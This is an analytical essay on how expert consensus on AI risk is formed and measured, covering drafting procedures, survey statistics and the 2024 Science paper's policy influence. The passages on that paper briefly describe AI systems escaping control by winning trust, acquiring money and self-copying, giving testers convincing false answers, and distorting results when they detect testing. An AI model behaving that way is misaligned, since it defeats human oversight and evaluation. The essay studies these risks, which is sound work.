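Separate chapters reduce the amount that everyone must agree on. The UN Panel divides its findings into seven domains, including economics, human rights and the science of AI, so a specialist in child safety does not have to settle a dispute about productivity statistics. The 2026 safety report has a lead for each of its three chapters and two lead writers for the whole report. Someone has to oversee the whole because findings that make sense by themselves can fit together badly. Tucker and colleagues see this problem in the UN report, which presents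 AI as an answer to pressing social problems but also argues that society must change a great deal before AI can help.

The Singapore drafters organized their text by stage of engineering work (assessing risk, developing a system, and controlling it after release) rather than by academic field. This brings together people from different disciplines who work on the same stage, but the boundaries between stages are unclear. For example, which section covers an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons depends on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

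### From first draft to final wording

The International AI Safety Report's writers first send early drafts to outside specialists. They then combine the chapters and send the result to the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. Under the 2024 procedures, the panel meets at least twice for each report, and the secretariat collates its comments. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may use sources that have not been peer reviewed if they are of high quality. The procedures also require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

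The UN Panel had much less time. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and were expected to report to the Global Dialogue on 6 July. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in about three months. Most of them have full-time jobs elsewhere. Three staff of the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, though the United Nations did not have to approve the findings.

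The Singapore process was quicker still, because an eight-member committee based the draft on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other existing research agendas and surveys. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers published the final text on 8 May 2025, 12 days after the conference. The 2026 update started from the 2025 text, so participants could edit a document that many of them had already accepted.

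A research agenda is also easy to agree on. If one participant wants more work on testing and another wants more on monitoring, the drafters can include both. The 2025 drafters wrote that they had tried to include topics from academia, industry and civil society. But a list that includes everyone's priorities gives a research funder little help in choosing among them. The 2026 drafters partly addressed this by identifying the directions that experts judged most urgent in each policy area.

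### Who has the last word

Under the 2024 procedures for the International AI Safety Report, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording. He and the secretariat must first try to bring the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus, and he decides if they fail. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

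It is not clear how far these rules governed the second edition. The procedures called for a review before any further report, and their rules on disputes covered only the two versions of the first one. The UK government (2025) states that the first full report followed the procedures. On its web page for the *International AI Safety Report*, the latest change-log entry, dated 4 July 2025, records a new list of panel members but no new procedures, and the page still mentioned the right to have dissent noted. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the Chair has ultimate responsibility and that the panel gave only technical feedback. The practice seems to have continued without a published revision, so it is somewhat unclear whether a dissenting panel member still has the right to a footnote.

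The General Assembly gave the UN Panel no decision rule. In the preliminary report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous") and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. They do not say how many objections it takes to remove a finding, or what happens to a minority view. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish both rules.

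Governments give final approval to the IPCC's summaries, line by line. A government that has accepted every line will find it hard to reject the science later. This is one reason the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that the UN involve member states deeply in its reports on AI. The think tank also warned that wider participation would make the work slower and its purpose less clear.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the University of Oxford, argued that the IPCC's search for consensus was too slow for a yearly report on a fast-changing technology. It proposed that independent experts write the report by consensus and include every credible position, and that a council of 40 states then vote on it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but each change to the experts' wording would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 states.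 If the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, approval would also need a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could block publication. The General Assembly gave states no vote on the text.

The best-documented numerical rule comes from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI, where each of the 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants (Future of Life Institute, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar*, 2017). The organisers condensed a long list of published opinions into principles and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then revised the principles, sometimes producing several rival versions of one. A final survey measured support for every version.

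| Text | Who settles the wording | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair | Consensus of the advisory panel if possible; otherwise none |
| UN Panel's preliminary report | The 40 members | "Broad" agreement, with no published threshold |
| Singapore Consensus | The drafters, after rounds of comment | "Broad consensus", with no published threshold |
| IPCC summary for policymakers | Governments, with the scientific authors | Consensus on each line |
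| Asilomar AI Principles | Conference participants | 90% for each principle |
| Oxford proposal for the UN | Experts, then a council of 40 states | Two-thirds of states to amend or approve |

### Does consensus make a text vague?

A common complaint about consensus texts is that they contain only what nobody objects to. This is more likely when every member must approve each sentence. Suppose a hypothetical panel of 40 members votes on a sentence, and each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting. Under a unanimity rule, the sentence has about a 13% chance of passing (0.95^40). Under a 90% rule, which allows up to four objections, the chance is 95%. Even if each member's chance of objecting is only 2%, the sentence has just a 45% chance of passing unanimously.

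To give a sentence a 95% chance of unanimous approval, the drafter must reduce each member's chance of objecting from 5% to about 0.13%. Replacing "will" with "may" is often enough to do this, whereas better evidence will not usually do it by the next meeting.

People with similar training tend to object to the same things, so real objections are not independent. If the 40 members form ten groups of four who always vote together, and each group has a 5% chance of objecting, the sentence passes a unanimity rule 60% of the time and a 90% rule 91% of the time. A panel of like-minded people can therefore agree unanimously on blunt text, while a panel that the UN has chosen for its variety would have to write more cautiously to reach unanimity. This is a good reason for the UN panel not to require it.

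Evidence from climate science suggests that consensus reports can be timid. Mahony describes a 2007 article in which Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the IPCC's fourth assessment did policymakers a disservice by leaving out the more extreme and uncertain projections of sea-level rise. They reasoned that people who run coastal cities would want to know about a possible rise of seven metres or more, even if it was very unlikely. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues looked at a range of IPCC projections and concluded that the panel's procedures tend to "err on the side of least drama".

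The Asilomar principles are more vague than timid. Two signatories drew nearly opposite conclusions from the principle that, as there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, agreed with it but worried that it implied an immediate danger from superhuman AI, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

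By the arithmetic above, a 90% rule should allow sharper wording than this, but a lower threshold helps only if the drafters use the freedom it gives them. The organisers also tested rival versions of a principle against one another, and a version that people can read in several ways has an advantage in such a comparison.

The complaint applies less well to the UN Panel. Critics have accused the IPCC of alarmism as well as caution, and Tucker and colleagues think the UN Panel gave catastrophic risk too much prominence. But the panel's warning is imprecise as well as alarming. It writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability or date. A member who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could sign it as readily as one who expects it within ten years. Tucker and colleagues recommend calibrated language,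 meaning fixed terms for how strong the evidence is for each claim and how confident readers should be in it.

They also want the panel to print competing views, with the basis for each, wherever members disagree. The preliminary report does list seven subjects on which the evidence is weak. On productivity, it explains that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. This tells readers why the published forecasts disagree, but not whether the panel's own members do. A minister should probably respond differently to forty people who all say "we do not know" than to twenty who say yes and twenty who say no. Morse and colleagues also favour including all credible positions, both to show how uncertain the experts are and to help a committee finish a single report.

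One argument against publishing dissent is that agreement gives a report much of its authority. Mahony lists seeking consensus among the practices that maintain the IPCC's credibility, and a government that wants to do nothing could quote a dissenting footnote as proof that the science is unsettled. But leaving dissent out is also risky, because a member who disagrees can tell a journalist.

Another reply is that a rule to include every credible position still requires someone to decide which positions are credible. Under the Oxford plan, the experts would decide this by consensus, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

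Noting every objection would also be impractical. In the illustration, a text of 100 sentences would attract about 200 objections, and few people would read a report with 200 footnotes. If only sentences with five or more objectors carried a note, there would be about five notes, and readers would see where a sizeable minority disagreed. The International AI Safety Report's procedures are more generous, since any advisory panel member who still disagrees can have a note. The contents list of the 2026 edition has no appendix of differing views, so any such notes would have to be in the footnotes.

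## What agreement among experts shows and how surveys measure it

Experts may agree on a claim because it is true, but they may also agree because they read the same papers, trained in the same departments or settled on wording that committed them to little. Their agreement is evidence for the claim only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if it were false.

### When agreement counts as evidence

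Philosophers of science give most weight to agreement between people who reached a conclusion by independent methods. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Some estimates came from the jittering of tiny grains in water, others from radioactive decay or the blue of the sky. The methods were so different that a single mistake was very unlikely to have made their results match, and most of the remaining sceptics accepted that atoms exist.

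Agreement is also stronger evidence when the experts come from different fields. If economists and biologists accept a claim that computer scientists first made, the agreement is less likely to result from something computer scientists overlooked.

Experts also need shared standards of evidence. If they interpret a claim differently or disagree about what would count against it, their signatures may stand for different opinions, as happened with the Asilomar principle on the limits of future AI. Diversity makes shared standards somewhat harder to reach, because a biologist may want an experiment where a computer scientist accepts an argument about what a more capable system would do.

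Some claims about AI risk meet these standards better than others. Company tests, academic benchmarks and real attacks all provide evidence on whether AI helps hackers. Estimates of the chance of human extinction have no track record to check, and many of them rely on a small body of arguments. Agreement among the same panel of experts is therefore better evidence about hacking than about extinction.

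### The effective number of opinions

A formula from statistics shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, and the errors of each have the same variance, s². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is s²/n. If each pair of experts has errors with an average correlation of r, it is larger, s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average is then only as precise as one from a smaller number of fully independent experts:

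n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 40 experts, this effective number is about 8 when r is 0.1 and about 3 when r is 0.3. It cannot exceed 1/r, however many people join. When r is 0.1, a thousand signatories are equivalent to 9.9 independent opinions, only slightly more than the 8 from 40 experts. An organiser who wants better evidence should therefore look for people who are likely to be wrong in different ways.

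The difference matters a lot. As a rough illustration, suppose each independent endorsement doubles the odds that a claim is true. Starting from even odds, three endorsements raise them to 8 to 1, and eight raise them to 256 to 1. Forty would raise them to about a trillion to 1, which is more confidence than anyone has in any panel.

The formula uses the correlation between the experts' errors, not their opinions, and nobody can measure those errors until the answer is known. The values 0.1 and 0.3 are therefore illustrations. A single average also hides clusters, such as two schools of thought that agree internally but hardly at all with each other.

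More seriously, the formula accounts only for scatter in the experts' estimates. If worried people are more likely to study AI risk, all the experts may overestimate it by a similar amount, and averaging will not remove that bias. The formula also assumes that every expert is equally competent. Panel members who correct one another's mistakes in discussion become more accurate as well as more alike, but the formula includes only the disadvantage of being more alike.

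### What surveys add

A negotiated text shows only one thing about its authors' agreement: they all accepted the text. A survey can show how many people hold a view and how widely the others differ. Respondents usually answer alone, so a famous colleague has less influence on them. But the results depend on which questions the researchers ask and who chooses to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, and that rewording a question can change the results substantially.

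Campaigners and sceptics both quote a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which included a question on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The survey included several questions about extreme outcomes, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

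*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% figure as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. The figure does not establish such a consensus, since the other 62% gave a lower probability on that question. The claim could still be right, because many people would call even a 5% chance of extinction a significant threat.

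The average can also hide a wide spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI solved one in 2026. A joint statement by the same experts would probably not have shown this division.

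Another difficulty is that AI can change between the time a survey is taken and the time its results are reported. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) covered a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, which its authors called the largest social science survey of the field. They collected the answers in summer 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

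### Surveys of safety measures

Experts have found it easier to agree on safety measures than on probabilities. The May 2023 survey asked them to rate safety practices at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It did not collect the reasons for their ratings. The survey's most popular policies reappeared in the *Science* paper.

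For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) approached 303 specialists in AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 76 replied (25%). The respondents rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help. The figures were 70–86% for risk assessments before release, 62–87% for outside audits, and 51–78% for a limit on risk or capability that would halt development if crossed.

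The instructions probably raised these figures, because respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible, but only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, which would have to implement the measures. About half of the 27 measures came partly from the 2023 study, so the two surveys' questions overlap.

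### The 2026 Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously in several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round. The team invited 826 people directly or on colleagues' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, so the survey has no overall response rate. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the panel.

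Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. If nobody took new measures against AI risks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and the concentration of power (18.0%). If governments and organisations took cost-effective precautions, the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

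In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. A wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone, so the study's figures are not probabilities of mass death. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Forecasters in tournaments with far stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

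The "18 of 24" finding isn't a consensus either. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on who was vulnerable and who was responsible, requiring at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it. They didn't apply this test to severity, for which they reported averages, and they noted that experts differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. When all the experts chose their three main concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

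Experts agreed more on who was responsible for dealing with the risks. For most risks, they reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible, and they rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the survey results, attributes three policy implications to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. But the survey did not ask which measures would work, so the implications are the research team's inferences.

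The 272 participants' opinions are not all independent. Experts who see the group's answers may move towards them for good reasons or simply to fit in. Many of the paper's co-authors were also on the expert panel, and co-authors Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers it effectively zero. To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

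Respondents' answers formed two clusters, a division that a single average correlation would hide. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving one, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

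Field also found that many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. One such term is "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

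The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers were fellows of a single Cambridge programme.

Field's survey included a small experiment on persuasion. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the dangers by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. They rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

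This tested the effect of arguments. To test the effect of consensus, researchers would tell some participants what share of experts agree and compare them with participants who were not told. They would first have to choose a figure. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Both figures are accurate, but a participant who saw only one could easily misjudge what experts think.

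### Signatories and the wider field

The number of signatures on a public statement does not show what share of the people who read it chose to sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That many insiders, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, are plainly worth listening to, but the total leaves out any colleagues who read the statement and declined to sign.

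Pachocki and seven of the 2024 *Science* paper's authors also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so these texts are not wholly separate evidence.

Surveys give the statements solid support on some points and much less on others.

| Position | Survey result |
|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk | 77% agree (Field) |
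| Developers are highly or primarily responsible for addressing risks | Consensus for most risks (Saeri and colleagues) |
| Outside audits reduce risk | 62–87% agree, depending on the risk (Uuk and colleagues) |
| Warnings of catastrophe are not exaggerated | 43% say they are generally overstated (Field) |
| AGI is close enough to worry about now | 42% say it is too far away (Field) |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment is a serious possibility | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (2023 survey of AI researchers) |

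Expert opinion on slowing development may have moved towards the signatories' position. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. How well this result represents the field depends on which researchers answered the survey.

Estimates reported in the news are often far above the 2023 median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures rest on different assumptions, so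 averaging them would be meaningless.

Self-selection can produce a similar gap. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, audience members answered a version of the 2023 extinction question. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions other possible reasons for the difference, including a change in the question and more than two years of AI progress, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

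The surveys also provide little evidence on whether experts in rival countries agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the risks are and which methods would best address them. It predicts that the experts would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but that their views would converge as the risks became more apparent.

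### The dissenters' case

Some of the best-known dissenters think AI is very powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they deny that these capabilities will determine how fast society changes, because people and organisations take time to adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery without shortening the years of clinical trials that follow.

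Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. This assumption leads the chiefs to promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics to see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They think institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of caution that impedes progress.

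Their second argument concerns self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and accelerates its own development. They say most tests of this use tasks with easily checked answers, at which AI has improved rapidly. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Such a result can go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

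On policy, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society cannot rely on well-behaved models or on keeping dangerous ones from people who would misuse them. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. By this reasoning, a consensus statement that mainly asks a few companies for restraint leaves out much of the necessary work.

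Other dissenters doubt the technical premises. Klainerman, a mathematician, argues that AI's recent results in mathematics do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Some of Field's respondents objected to extrapolating from trend lines, and one said that anyone who could do so reliably would be rich from the stock market. Others thought that language models had no motives of their own, or that companies using AI unethically were a more pressing danger than AI itself.

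There is also a case against relying on experts for these probabilities at all. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) do. They add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Large panels do not correct for this.

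### Replies to the dissenters

In a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be correct.

A better reply is that the obstacles may slow benefits more than harm. A new medicine has to pass clinical trials, but a cyberattack needs no approval. Hospitals and water companies are slow to repair their software, which may even help attackers. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by emphasizing resilience, but their own account implies that resilience will also take time to build.

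*Pacing the Frontier* offers evidence from AI company employees, who see systems that outsiders do not, though working at an AI company may also lead people to expect too much of its products. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It also says that the size of any acceleration is hard to predict.

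Selection can also bias surveys in the other direction. People who expect AI to be disastrous, or to come to nothing, may never become AI researchers, so a survey of the field could understate how common both views are.

Even a low probability of catastrophe may warrant action. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could still want governments to act, given what is at stake.

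This helps explain why experts who disagree about extinction can support the same precautions. Bommasani, one of the three dissenters, also co-wrote the 2024 survey that found strong support for incident reporting and outside audits. Someone who fears loss of control may want incident reports as an early warning, while someone who thinks that fear is exaggerated may want them for tracking fraud or faulty medical advice. Because these two people hold opposed views of AI, their agreement is better evidence for reporting than agreement between people who share a worldview. A halt to frontier development is harder to justify from both views, since it appeals mainly to people who already think the danger is extreme.

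## The 2024 consensus paper in Science and what became of its recommendations

The consensus paper in *Science* is a useful test of whether expert agreement changes policy, because its recommendations are specific enough to check. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues deliberately timed its release around the AI summits. They posted the first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit. The *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, followed on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met again in Seoul. In the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, co-author Philip Torr called on the summit to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

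The release also said that so large and international a group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. That is debatable, since IDAIS scientists had agreed on red lines in Beijing two months earlier. *Science* ran the paper as a Policy Forum, its format for policy commentary, and the 25 authors did not speak for the whole field. The publisher's own announcement, in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, said there was "a lack of consensus" on how to manage the risks.

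The first version already contained most of the recommendations. Over the next seven months, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and EU negotiators settled the text of the AI Act. The *Science* version cites all three and argues that they fall short. It also adds proposals for rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and for a formal duty on developers to show that their systems are safe.

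### The argument

Bengio and colleagues think AI could outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Companies can afford much larger training runs. At the end of 2022, Alphabet alone held about $114 billion in cash and securities, roughly 1,000 times what OpenAI's chief executive said GPT-4 had cost. AI also helps to write software and design chips, which speeds up further development. The researchers see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, since software works faster than people and developers can make millions of copies of it.

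"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" then turns to autonomous AI, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and a malicious user could give them harmful ones. The paper describes two ways people might lose control. A system might gain influence by winning people's trust, acquiring money and copying itself across servers, as computer worms do. People might also hand over control because of competition, which could worry even someone who finds the first route far-fetched. A company that pays staff to check every AI decision may lose business to one that does not, and armies face similar pressure.

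Finally, Bengio and colleagues argue that preparation is lagging. According to the Oxford release, only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. More capable models will not solve every technical problem, because they are also better at exploiting weak oversight, for example by giving false answers that testers find convincing. Even if the technical problems were solved, governments would lack the institutions to enforce safe practice. Climate change took decades to be recognized, and Bengio and colleagues fear that there will not be that much time with AI.

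Much of the urgency of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" depends on its claim that AI could develop quickly. The paper cannot prove this and does not claim to, so it proposes rules whose strictness depends on how fast AI actually develops.

### Rules that trigger at capability milestones

Under this proposal, governments would write strict requirements now, but these would apply only once AI reached specified capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. For instance, a law might require military-grade security only for models that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

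One reason for this approach is that legislatures are slow. The EU took three years to adopt its AI Act, and ChatGPT appeared partway through. Another is that people with different forecasts can support the same rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can accept restrictions on systems capable of it, because they expect the restrictions never to apply.

The main weakness of these triggers is that capabilities are hard to measure reliably. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers discover some capabilities only during training or well after release, when a trigger may be too late. The International AI Safety Report warns that models can also distort test results when they detect that they are being tested.

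Lawmakers have so far preferred triggers that are easier to measure. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering, and that building a model of a given standard now takes less computing power than it once did.

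Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. But only the Legislature can adopt the changes, which brings back the delay that automatic triggers are supposed to avoid.

### Why developers should bear the burden of proof

If regulators must prove that a system is dangerous before they can act, gaps in testing favour the developer. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but testers may fail to find one only because they asked the wrong questions. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly acquire the expertise to find every problem themselves. They therefore want developers to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are within acceptable limits.

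"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" takes the idea of a safety case from aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case identifies what could go wrong, describes the precautions and gives reasons to believe they will work. Weaker systems need less evidence. If a model cannot write working malicious software, its developer can simply demonstrate that. Otherwise, the developer has to show why the model's safeguards will hold.

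Under the paper's proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts and outside auditors to examine the safety case, and hold the developer liable if its claims prove false. These checks address the objection that companies would be assessing their own safety. Without them, a safety case could become a long document that nobody challenges.

A harder objection is that nobody may know how to make a valid safety case for a very capable autonomous system, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" partly accepts this, and calls for governments to be ready to halt development of exceptionally capable systems "until adequate protections are ready".

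Bengio and Russell also rejected the complaint that licences would protect large companies from competition. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", since only developers of the largest models would need one. He worried instead that companies would persuade legislators to weaken the rules. Russell noted that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, yet tens of thousands of cafes and restaurants open every year. The comparison is a little unfair, because it is clearer what an inspector should check in a kitchen than in an AI model.

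### Four tests of influence

A government may adopt what a paper recommends for reasons unrelated to the paper. Timing, shared wording, explicit citation and the testimony of officials help to separate influence from coincidence.

Dates can rule out the paper's influence on a policy more easily than they can establish it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to capabilities, in September 2023, before the October 2023 version of the paper, so the paper cannot have inspired it. In Seoul, 16 companies announced similar commitments on 21 May 2024, one day after the *Science* version appeared, so the negotiators must have agreed on the text earlier. They could have read the October version or Anthropic's policy, and the dates do not show which influenced them.

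In April 2024 four US senators proposed federal oversight of frontier AI in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office. The title resembles that of the *Science* paper, but such common wording is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The senators published first, and the paper's October 2023 version did not have "extreme" in its title. A more likely common source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper that Bengio co-wrote and the *Science* paper cites. The phrase also has different meanings in the two texts. The senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, while Bengio and colleagues are at least as worried about loss of control.

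*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, the ITU, lists the paper among its references. The California report cites it to support a general remark that good governance requires an understanding of context. These citations show that someone involved knew the paper existed, but not that it changed a decision. The lack of a citation in a statute is little evidence that the paper had no influence, because statutes rarely have footnotes.

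Officials can say what persuaded them, which documents alone cannot establish. But they have reasons to flatter experts or to present a political bargain as a scientific conclusion. Their testimony is most convincing when it is specific, they have nothing to gain from it, and drafts of the law changed in the way they describe.

A policy could pass all four tests and still have happened without the paper. The best available check is what policymakers were planning before they read the experts' advice, and California's record of this is unusually clear.

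### California: a report with a traceable effect

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire independent auditors. It would also have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation needed a better empirical basis. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on frontier AI.

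In its June 2025 report, the group set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", without arguing for or against any bill. It mainly argued that governments know too little about what AI developers do. It cited an index in which 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. As a warning, it described how tobacco companies confirmed in private that smoking was harmful while paying to keep the public in doubt. The group therefore concluded that developers should publish their safety practices, outsiders should check them, employees should be able to report dangers, and a government body should collect reports of incidents. It had published a draft in March and received more than 60 responses before finishing the report.

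Meanwhile Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the February 2025 version mainly protected whistleblowers, and safety campaigners were disappointed that it lacked the earlier bill's reporting and auditing rules. After the report came out, the bill grew to include published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

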